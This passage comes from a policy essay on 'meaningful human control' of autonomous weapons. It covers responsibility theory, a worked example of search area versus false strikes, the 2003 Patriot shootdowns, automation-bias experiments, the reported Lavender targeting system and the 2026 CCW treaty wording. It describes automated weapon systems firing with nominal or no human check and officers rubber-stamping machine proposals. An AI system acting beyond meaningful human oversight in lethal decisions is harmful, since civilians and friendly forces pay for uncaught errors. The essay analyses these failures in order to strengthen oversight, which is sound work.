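Basing the standard on current practice keeps it realistic. Horowitz and Scharre argue that states would never adopt a standard that banned weapons they already use without controversy. But this approach also gives current practice a great deal of authority. Militaries came to accept automatic ship defences under narrow conditions, which is little evidence that similar software would be acceptable for hunting vehicles on land. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should determine future expectations.

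Philosophers have tried to explain why conditions like these amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second. The paper treats the weapon as part of the process by which humans act, and turns the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

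**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies shows how a system can give the right answers without tracking the right property. It was almost always right, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

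The test therefore concerns how the system would behave if the facts were different. To pass, it must detect whether children are present at a target and change its behaviour as the commander's reasons require. A weapon that identifies tanks by their heat could destroy a hundred of them in a desert trial without a mistake and still fail this test, because the desert contained nothing else warm that it could confuse with a tank. A high score is evidence of passing only if the trial included cases in which a mistaken rule and a correct one give different results.

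**Tracing** means that someone can follow the outcome back to a person with the right understanding. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we still hold the driver responsible because the crash resulted from an earlier, sober choice to drink before driving. At least one person involved in a weapon's design or use must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

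A weapon can fail the requirement that one person have both kinds of understanding even when everyone involved is sincere and has signed the required forms. Suppose the programmers know exactly how the software fails but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software, perhaps because of poor training or automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Nobody has both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

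Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the awkward result that, on their account, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the crime is easy to trace. Control in this sense guarantees that someone can be held responsible for a crime, but not that the weapon will be used lawfully. Horowitz and Scharre require operators to have enough information to judge whether an attack is legal, so for them a commander who lacks that information has failed to exercise control.

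### One person or many

Few people in a modern air force both choose a target and hit it. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof examines a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. The pilot did not select the compound. In planned strikes like this one, which Horowitz and Scharre also describe, lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already approved the target. Everything the pilot knows about the target before releasing the bomb may come from sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the bomb.

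Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that analysis should centre on the whole process of military targeting. On this view, control belongs to an organisation and is spread over many people and stages, so looking only at the final operator misses most of it. For example, an observer in the cockpit of an F-16 might conclude that the pilot has little control, even though no one would call the aircraft an autonomous weapon.

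The description is convincing, but spreading control also makes it easier to lose. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief on military AI, treats agency spread over many places and networked systems as a fundamental operational, ethical and legal challenge with no straightforward solution. A planner may assume that the operator will check for civilians, while the operator assumes that the planner already has. Horowitz and Scharre let people divide the work as long as each is accountable for their own part. The tracing condition is more demanding, because it requires someone to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for what it does.

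Scholars disagree more sharply about how early the last human decision may come. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Asaro, who requires an operator to decide close to the time of each attack, with the lawyer Mark Roorda. Roorda argues that commanders keep sufficient control without an operator at that stage if they have properly followed a procedure such as NATO's before sending the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders can do everything the procedure would require. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, thinks a general would have to consider the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that battlespace, its resistance to enemy tampering, the need for closer supervision, whether it could be deactivated at once, and the training of its operators.

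Roff and Moyes more firmly reject control exercised only by senior commanders. The law obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, and they read this as requiring a human legal judgement at the tactical level, where a unit strikes a specific target. In their view, a general's orders for a whole campaign cannot replace that judgement, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order and a new legal judgement. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise reject control that is limited to planning.

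The F-16 example helps show what divides the two sides. The planners examined one compound at a known location and asked whether it was a lawful target. The pilot could rely on their work because they had assessed the same object the bomb would hit. Planners who send a loitering munition to hunt a type of vehicle can assess only a category and an area, even if many lawyers take part. How good that assessment is depends heavily on how narrow the category and area are.

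### A search in numbers

An example with invented figures illustrates this dependence. Suppose an autonomous weapon looks for armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. In one kind of countryside, it mistakes something else, such as a tractor, for one at a rate of 0.001 times per square kilometre per hour. If the rate is constant, the expected number of false matches is the rate multiplied by the area searched and the search time.

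| Area | Time | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | half an hour | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 4 km² | 10 hours | 0.04 | 4% |
| 400 km² | half an hour | 0.2 | 18% |
| 400 km² | 10 hours | 4 | 98% |

The last column also assumes that the errors are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of errors.

The sensor and software are the same in every row. A commander who chooses the bottom row over the top one makes false matches 2,000 times as frequent, and a manufacturer would have to cut the error rate by the same factor to offset that choice. Limits on area and time are therefore a real form of control, even though nobody operates the weapon after launch. Article 36 (2016) also argues that a larger area and a longer duration necessarily mean less control when environments are equally complex, but adds that a large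 stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

Capping the number of engagements, by contrast, limits the damage without making the first strike any more likely to be right. Suppose the weapon in the bottom row may strike only once, and there are no real armoured vehicles in the area. The expected number of wrongful strikes drops from 4 to about 0.98, but the chance of one remains 98 per cent. If a supervising operator stopped nine out of ten mistaken strikes, the expected number would fall from 4 to 0.4, which is still 200 times the figure for the small search without supervision.

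The arithmetic depends on an error rate that a commander may not know. For example, testers might measure it in a desert, but the army might use the weapon in farmland at harvest time, when there are tractors in every field. As Article 36 stresses, predictability depends on the combination of a technology and a particular environment, so a manufacturer can't guarantee it for the weapon alone.

Real errors also tend to cluster. Ten tractors on the way to the same market could produce ten false matches within minutes, which an average over many searches would hide. In the table, a tractor with one driver and a bus with forty children each count as one false match. Limits on area and time reduce the number of mistakes but not their severity.

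Attacking a correctly matched target can also be unlawful, for example when a real armoured vehicle is parked beside a hospital. The table omits such cases because the sensor worked as intended. To deal with them, somebody has to know what is happening in the area while the weapon is there. Searching 4 km² for ten hours gives the same expected number of false matches as searching 400 km² for six minutes, but the commander's knowledge of the small area becomes outdated as people come and go during the day, while knowledge of the large area is incomplete from the start.

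In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's university, Cook recommends judging any proposed system by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are the two quantities a commander can vary in the table. Neither can replace discernment, and a treaty that set only maximum areas and durations would not cover it.

Limits on each attack also do not cap the total number of false matches. An army that launched the small search 2,000 times would again expect four false matches, even though each attack stayed well within its limits. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the searches achieve and who was living in the places searched.

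### Whether the phrase is too vague for law

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appeared to settle the problem while states went on disagreeing. Ekelhof later wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

Article 36 replied that critics had focused on the wrong word. States could write "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead of "meaningful", as several prefer to, but they would still have to work out which elements of control they required. This is a fair reply to critics who prefer another adjective, but it won't reassure those who think none of these adjectives belongs in a treaty.

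The laws of war offer a better defence, because they already rely on open standards. Attackers must take all "feasible" precautions, but no treaty specifies how long they must watch a building before bombing it. Proportionality is even more open, and Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies between expected civilian harm and military advantage. Commanders make the judgement, others criticise it, and the law develops through the argument. If this much vagueness disqualified a rule, some of the most important protections for civilians would be disqualified too.

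The comparison with "feasible" only partly favours meaningful human control. Military lawyers can draw on decades of manuals, training and disputed cases to interpret "feasible", while meaningful human control began with none. They may disagree about how much was feasible on a given day, but they agree on what the word measures. Advocates of meaningful human control have disagreed about whether humans must control the weapon, its functions or the attack. Practice can gradually settle how much control is enough, but a treaty has to specify what humans must control.

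Commanders apply the "feasible" standard to circumstances they can see, but a ban on weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control must also let engineers determine, years before any battle, whether a design is legal. Some designs would be easy to judge, such as a weapon that sets its own missions and cannot be limited in where it goes. For most, the answer depends on how an army uses them, as with the searching weapon above. This favours an outright ban on the extreme designs and rules of use for the others.

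Careful drafting could remove much of the remaining vagueness, and the Convention's own protocol on mines offers a precedent. The 1996 version defines feasible precautions and then lists circumstances to consider, including the mines' effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield exists, and the availability of alternatives. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly require human control over each attack and list what counts towards it, such as the area, the duration, the types of target, the number of engagements, and what the operator knows. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, tentatively sketches the contents of such a protocol. Roff and Moyes concede that it may be difficult to specify how much of each element is enough, and they expect the decision to be political.

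The word "attack" may be a bigger weakness than the word "meaningful". Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law does not fix how close together the targets of one attack must be or how long it may last. A state could call a week of strikes across a province a single attack, have one officer approve it on the first morning, and claim that a human had controlled every attack. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will encourage states to stretch the term in this way, and they want the requirement of meaningful control to counter this by tying each attack to what a commander can foresee. For that to work, a treaty would need to limit the size and duration of an attack as well as require human control over it.

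## How human control fails in practice

A person can have the formal power to approve or stop a strike and still have little influence over what the weapon hits. Evidence for this comes from accident inquiries, experiments and reports about recent wars. The inquiries are the strongest evidence because investigators had wreckage, flight data and witness statements.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

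Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects detected by radar and guides missiles to intercept them. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

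The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began its descent, a symbol on the battery's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards the battery's crew. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. Their missile killed both men on board the Tornado instantly.

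The battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement, but most of what they relied on was faulty. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had failed without any warning to the aircrew, probably through a loss of power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

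Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. US Central Command investigated separately and found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, Central Command concluded that the crew had acted within existing procedures.

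After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard that contributed to the second loss, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped investigate the incidents. Batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy.

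An army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and so gave an order without understanding its effect.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, considered that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. In 30 days of war, the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is only one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 flights, but 18 per cent of all engagements. When real threats are this rare, a substantial share of even a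 very accurate system's alarms will be false, and a crew that has learned to trust the system will tend to believe them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show how control failed in particular cases, but not how often people wrongly defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

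Participants who could change their answer did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated probability of switching was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But some participants switched to correct answers, so the figures measure willingness to follow advice more than error.

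For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

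Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was the more common problem. This figure looks inflated, because the 516 trials for cadets are about the number expected if every easy round with AI advice was included, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The study counts people as following advice only if they switch answers, so a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

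The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but training may not have caused it. The cadets were already better at the task, answering 77 per cent of practice questions correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the test three years later than the civilians and had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. None had yet served as an officer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a much less reassuring result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had warned that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.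 When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were correct in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military procedure, and participants never found out whether their answers were right.

Experiments on serving or trained soldiers are rarer. *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence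 officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This study is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers will simply obey a machine, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is only one study and has clear limits. It compares trust in two sources, but an officer who approves fewer of a machine's proposals might still fail to pick out the bad ones. Lushenko's survey experiment in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) also questioned experienced officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it measured their trust, not whether they caught mistakes.

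The results differ partly because the tasks differed. West Point cadets could compare a visible wing or tail with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident beforehand than those who did not. People seem most likely to defer when they cannot check the answer themselves, which is when their approval adds the least protection.

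Laboratory tests may also understate the problem for reliable systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a tool get 500 targets right has more reason to trust it than a student who first used it ten minutes ago, and may be less prepared when it gets one wrong.

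### Lavender and the war in Iran

The best-known claims about human approval in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to the NZ Herald, gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred cases and knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong.

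The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outside researchers also disagree about the reports. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, treats the 20-second approvals as documented. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about review times were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

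Both sides accept that Israel used software to help find targets. The review times and the error rate remain allegations, supported by several insiders but no published records. If they are true, confirming that the target was a man might have revealed that a woman was carrying the phone, but it was almost useless against the most important mistake, which was the software wrongly marking a man as a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did exercise control when they set the threshold. That decision fixed roughly how many mistakes the army would tolerate, and the officer reviewing one name could do little to change it.

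The United States has been more open about its use of AI in the 2026 war against Iran. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a statement of 11 March in which Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. The main tool is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps to identify targets. An American army corps had earlier used it to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues write that in the Iran war it helped US forces to attack thousands of targets in a short time.

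Cooper's statement establishes who approved the strikes, but not how long those people looked or what they could check. Those questions became urgent when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. Press reports alleged that the military had mistaken the school for a base because of outdated satellite images, and that AI may have played a part. The US Defense Department told CNN that it was investigating. If old images were the cause, a reviewer who saw only those images would probably have made the same mistake, with or without AI.

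### Why approval becomes a formality

Lack of time is the most obvious cause of failure, and the number of proposed targets can matter as much as the urgency of any one. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or around nine years of full-time work. An army that speeds up the search for targets without adding reviewers is in effect deciding to shorten each review.

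A longer review helps only if the reviewer has information the system lacks. The Patriot crew had a minute, but apart from the unanswered query they had little to go on except the system's own classification. Israeli officers interviewed for the NZ Herald article worried that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how intelligence had been derived, so a commander could not tell whether a claim came from an analyst or an algorithm. Two reports may look like independent confirmation when both come from the same software.

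Automation can also make operators less able to supervise the system. Hawley explains that people who monitor a system rather than run it pay less attention over time and take longer to react when something unusual happens. The general in charge of the US air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". With less practice, operators also lose the skills they would need to overrule the machine. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away. A reviewer trained mainly on a system's output may therefore make the same errors as the system.

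Organisations also encourage approval. *Signals in the Noise* lists a culture that rewards speed over checking as one reason oversight breaks down. A Patriot crew might die if it hesitated over a real missile, but the rules excused a crew that fired at a false one in good faith. Under those incentives, approval can be reasonable for the individual even when it is dangerous across thousands of decisions. Kahn and colleagues note that people may be following official procedures when they trust software more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the operator isn't biased, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures.

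### Human error and possible remedies

People make deadly mistakes without automated targeting too. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists two from the days between the Patriot incidents. On 25 March 2003 a British tank fired on another outside Basra, killing two soldiers. Three days later an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a British vehicle, killing one soldier. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20 per cent of wartime casualties.

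People can also make a mistake by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Patriot also did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. The case for human control therefore depends on whether people and machines make different mistakes, and whether the person can notice the machine's, rather than on people being generally more accurate.

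Better training can help with this. After 2003 the US Army accepted that Patriot was sometimes wrong, added cases like the two shootdowns to its courses, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. During the war, the quickest remedy had been to require batteries to get Air Force permission before firing. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, and Hawley considered it lucky that no more ballistic missiles arrived.

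In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examine accidents with cars, airliners and air defences, and conclude that organisations can reduce over-reliance on automation through training, design and procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists specific measures. Reviewers can commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Managers can limit the workload and check a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping.

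The experiments suggest that asking people for an independent judgement first is sensible but not enough. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first, and usually abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Explanations made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the software's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. An interface probably helps most when it gives people something to check, such as the original image and its date. If it only gives reasons for the machine's conclusion, it may increase trust without making errors easier to find.

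### What a rule on approval would miss

A treaty that only required a person to approve each strike would have allowed the launch against the Tornado, because the crew had time to refuse, made the check they were supposed to make and decided to fire. It would have banned the automatic mode that destroyed the F/A-18, even against a mass missile attack. Hawley considers the mode justified in that case because operators who had to approve each launch could be overwhelmed.

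The US military already had a similar requirement for Patriot, which had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, the requirement had little effect on how the army built or used the system, and officials considered it met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

A more useful rule would set conditions for approval. The approver would need enough time to assess the kind of target proposed, at least some information from outside the system proposing it, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. Someone would also have to know what each command does in the weapon's current mode. An army could test these conditions by inserting known false targets into exercises and counting how many its officers catch, and the results might later serve as evidence of compliance. If officers caught only one false target in ten, their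 commander would have good reason to slow the process down.

Even good review lets through more mistaken strikes as the number of proposed targets grows. Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts who might identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that might generate 50 a day. Suppose 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong in both cases and the army strikes every target it approves. With no further review, the analysts' list would lead to 10 mistaken strikes a year. The AI would produce 18,250 proposals a year, of which 1,825 would be wrong, and reviewers who caught nine out of ten of those errors would still let through about 180.

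More strikes can also mean more destruction even when every target is lawful, because armies have usually lacked the capacity to attack everything the law allows. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have therefore considered rules that go beyond requiring human approval. Under one rule, a strike based on such software would be presumed illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would permit these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that stricter limits might tempt the defending side to hide more of its fighters among civilians.

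## The wording states agreed in September 2026

The elements text calls for "control and human judgement" so that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. It accepts indirect human control and does not require a person to approve each strike. Delegates spent much of their last week arguing about the word order in that phrase, because putting "human" before "judgement" rather than "control" leaves open whether a person must exercise the control.

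### Four formulas for the human role

"Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, is the most demanding of the four competing formulas in the talks. It makes human control a requirement in its own right, so a weapon that nobody controls does not meet it, even if the weapon never hits the wrong target. Belgium reminded other states on 1 September 2026 that many of them had started from this phrase, according to a United Nations transcript. It considered "human judgement and control" already a compromise.

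The American wording refers to "judgment" rather than "control". Under Directive 3000.09, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise all of this judgement before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive sets no fixed level, so the Pentagon can decide that a ship's gun and a loitering munition need different levels. The Congressional Research Service noted in January 2025 that US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review many new designs before development and again before the forces field them. Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 version of the directive.

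The chair's 2025 drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the November 2024 version put "control" before "judgement". "Context-appropriate" is a concession to the American point that no single level suits every weapon, while "control" is the campaigners' term. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS calls this judgement and control "needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that, in consultations held in January 2026, a few observers asked the drafters to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control.

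States adopted the phrase "control and human judgement", which keeps the earlier wording's link to legal compliance but reverses the order of the two nouns and drops "context-appropriate". The chair's September proposals covered context in a separate paragraph.

If a commander sent one loitering munition to search 400 square kilometres for a type of radar for ten hours, with no radio link after launch, its use would probably fail Article 36's conditions for meaningful human control. Nobody could know enough about so large an area for so long, and a second strike would need a new decision. The same use could pass the American test if the commander understood the weapon and senior officials had approved the design. Under the December draft, somebody would have to anticipate and control the weapon's effects adequately, partly by limiting area, duration and number of strikes, though the draft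 set no maximum for any of them. The test in the elements text also depends on the weapon's effects, but the text includes fewer measures.

### Why the order of the words mattered

The July 2026 draft still used the phrase "human judgement and control", where "human" applies to both nouns. In suggestions that delegates debated on Tuesday 1 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put "control" before "human judgement". "Human" then applied only to "judgement", so a procedure or a machine could in principle exercise control.

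Israel welcomed the change. It told the group that some readers would take the single concept "human judgement and control" to mean that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the system's design and operating limits, mission planning, and the decision to activate the system, without supervising every stage.

The United Kingdom took a broader view of control, describing human mechanisms as one part of a larger set of "measures of control", some of which apply to people and others to the weapon. People judge what the law requires, and the measures put that judgement into effect. A software boundary that keeps a munition inside its search area would be such a measure, even though no human acts when it operates.

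Pakistan replied that people take control measures just as they make judgements, since people define the area, limit the time, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. If the text says "human judgement" but only "control", Pakistan argued, it could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered the same day, also urged states to apply "human" to both nouns.

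Britain and Pakistan hardly differ on the software boundary, since a person drew it. They would differ over a weapon that can call off an attack on its own. Finland raised this case during the discussions, while arguing against a duty to keep a human able to intervene throughout. It observed that every weapon has a point of no return for direct human control, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort the attack. That may be a useful safety feature, and a government could argue that it counts towards a requirement for "control", but it could not count towards one for "human control".

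States split across their usual alliances. China, which regards judgement as part of human control, backed the original order along with Pakistan, Mexico and African states. Norway considered "human judgement and control" already a major concession and was very sceptical of reversing it, but would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance. Greece and Canada preferred the original order but could accept the new one. Sri Lanka wanted judgement first because guilt for a war crime depends on what a person intended and knew, and it feared that a commander whose role had shrunk to technical oversight would be hard to convict.

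The ICRC said the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Switzerland, Ireland and France had said much the same that morning. This view could have made the order matter less. It also answers Israel's worry, because control over effects can be complete before launch if the area is small and empty and the time is short.

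### A judgement before launch, or a capacity that lasts

Delegates disagreed more deeply about the next sentence. In the chair's version, humans exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with the laws of war. States on both sides disliked the proviso. Israel thought the proviso might require a human determination for each use, which it said the law does not require. Norway and Pakistan thought it demanded too little, because a determination before activation might be enough. Pakistan explained that a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, regardless of how well it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

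Bangladesh objected to the words "directly or indirectly", warning that they should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural. Nigeria asked for language ruling out nominal control. The US Army's experience with "positive human control" of its Patriot batteries shows that these concerns are justified.

Ireland proposed that people must also retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore objected, citing air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. It thought the Irish wording implied constant human control, which it considered impossible to put into practice and contrary to the idea of autonomy.

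Norway said it read the phrase differently, to mean that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. It proposed wording that expressly ruled out any need for constant direct control but covered cases where changing circumstances call for a reassessment. Norway's reading seems better, and Singapore's example does not refute it. A ship's crew cannot decide about every incoming missile, but it can take the gun out of automatic mode when a ferry comes into range.

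The United States was prepared to say that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but still saw a difference between taking care and being able to control the weapon. If care is enough, a diligent commander meets the standard even when launching a munition that nobody can redirect.

At six o'clock on Tuesday the chair told delegates that these paragraphs were "not in a comfortable position" and announced informal consultations for the following evening. The reversed order, with control before human judgement, stayed in the text. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting a week after adoption (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the chair describes a requirement of control and human judgement, with an explanation of how people exercise them. Italy still called it "human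 judgement and control" at the same meeting.

### The measures one by one

General formulas leave much open, so much of the practical content is in the accompanying measures. These were in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 38 of the chair's suggestions and paragraph 37 of the revised draft of 3 September. By the afternoon of 4 September they were in paragraph 36 again.

**A responsible chain of command** drew the least opposition. The December draft combined it with a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations". Every organised army already has a chain of command, so the assessment was the part that could change behaviour. Israel wanted to keep only the chain of command. The United States wanted to separate the two and specify that the assessment must cover expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage. That is more specific than the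 December wording and would be harder to satisfy with just a signature. In the revised draft, the chair kept both parts as separate measures.

The requirement to **anticipate and limit a weapon's effects** comes closest to what the ICRC means by control. The December draft asked states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use could adequately anticipate and control its effects. The 1 September text said that they "can limit" the effects. Bangladesh feared that such wording would make safeguards optional. The United States also thought "can" too weak, because being able to limit harm is not enough to satisfy the rules on attacks. It wanted measures that "adjust" as well as restrict, because moving an attack to another hour or place may protect civilians better than shortening it.

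Anticipating a weapon's effects requires understanding the weapon, and the wording on this became looser. Under the December draft, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair said when presenting the revised draft that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that these "can be understood". The chair's summary of the adopted text uses the same phrase. A weapon with a clear manual could meet this standard even if its commander had never read the manual.

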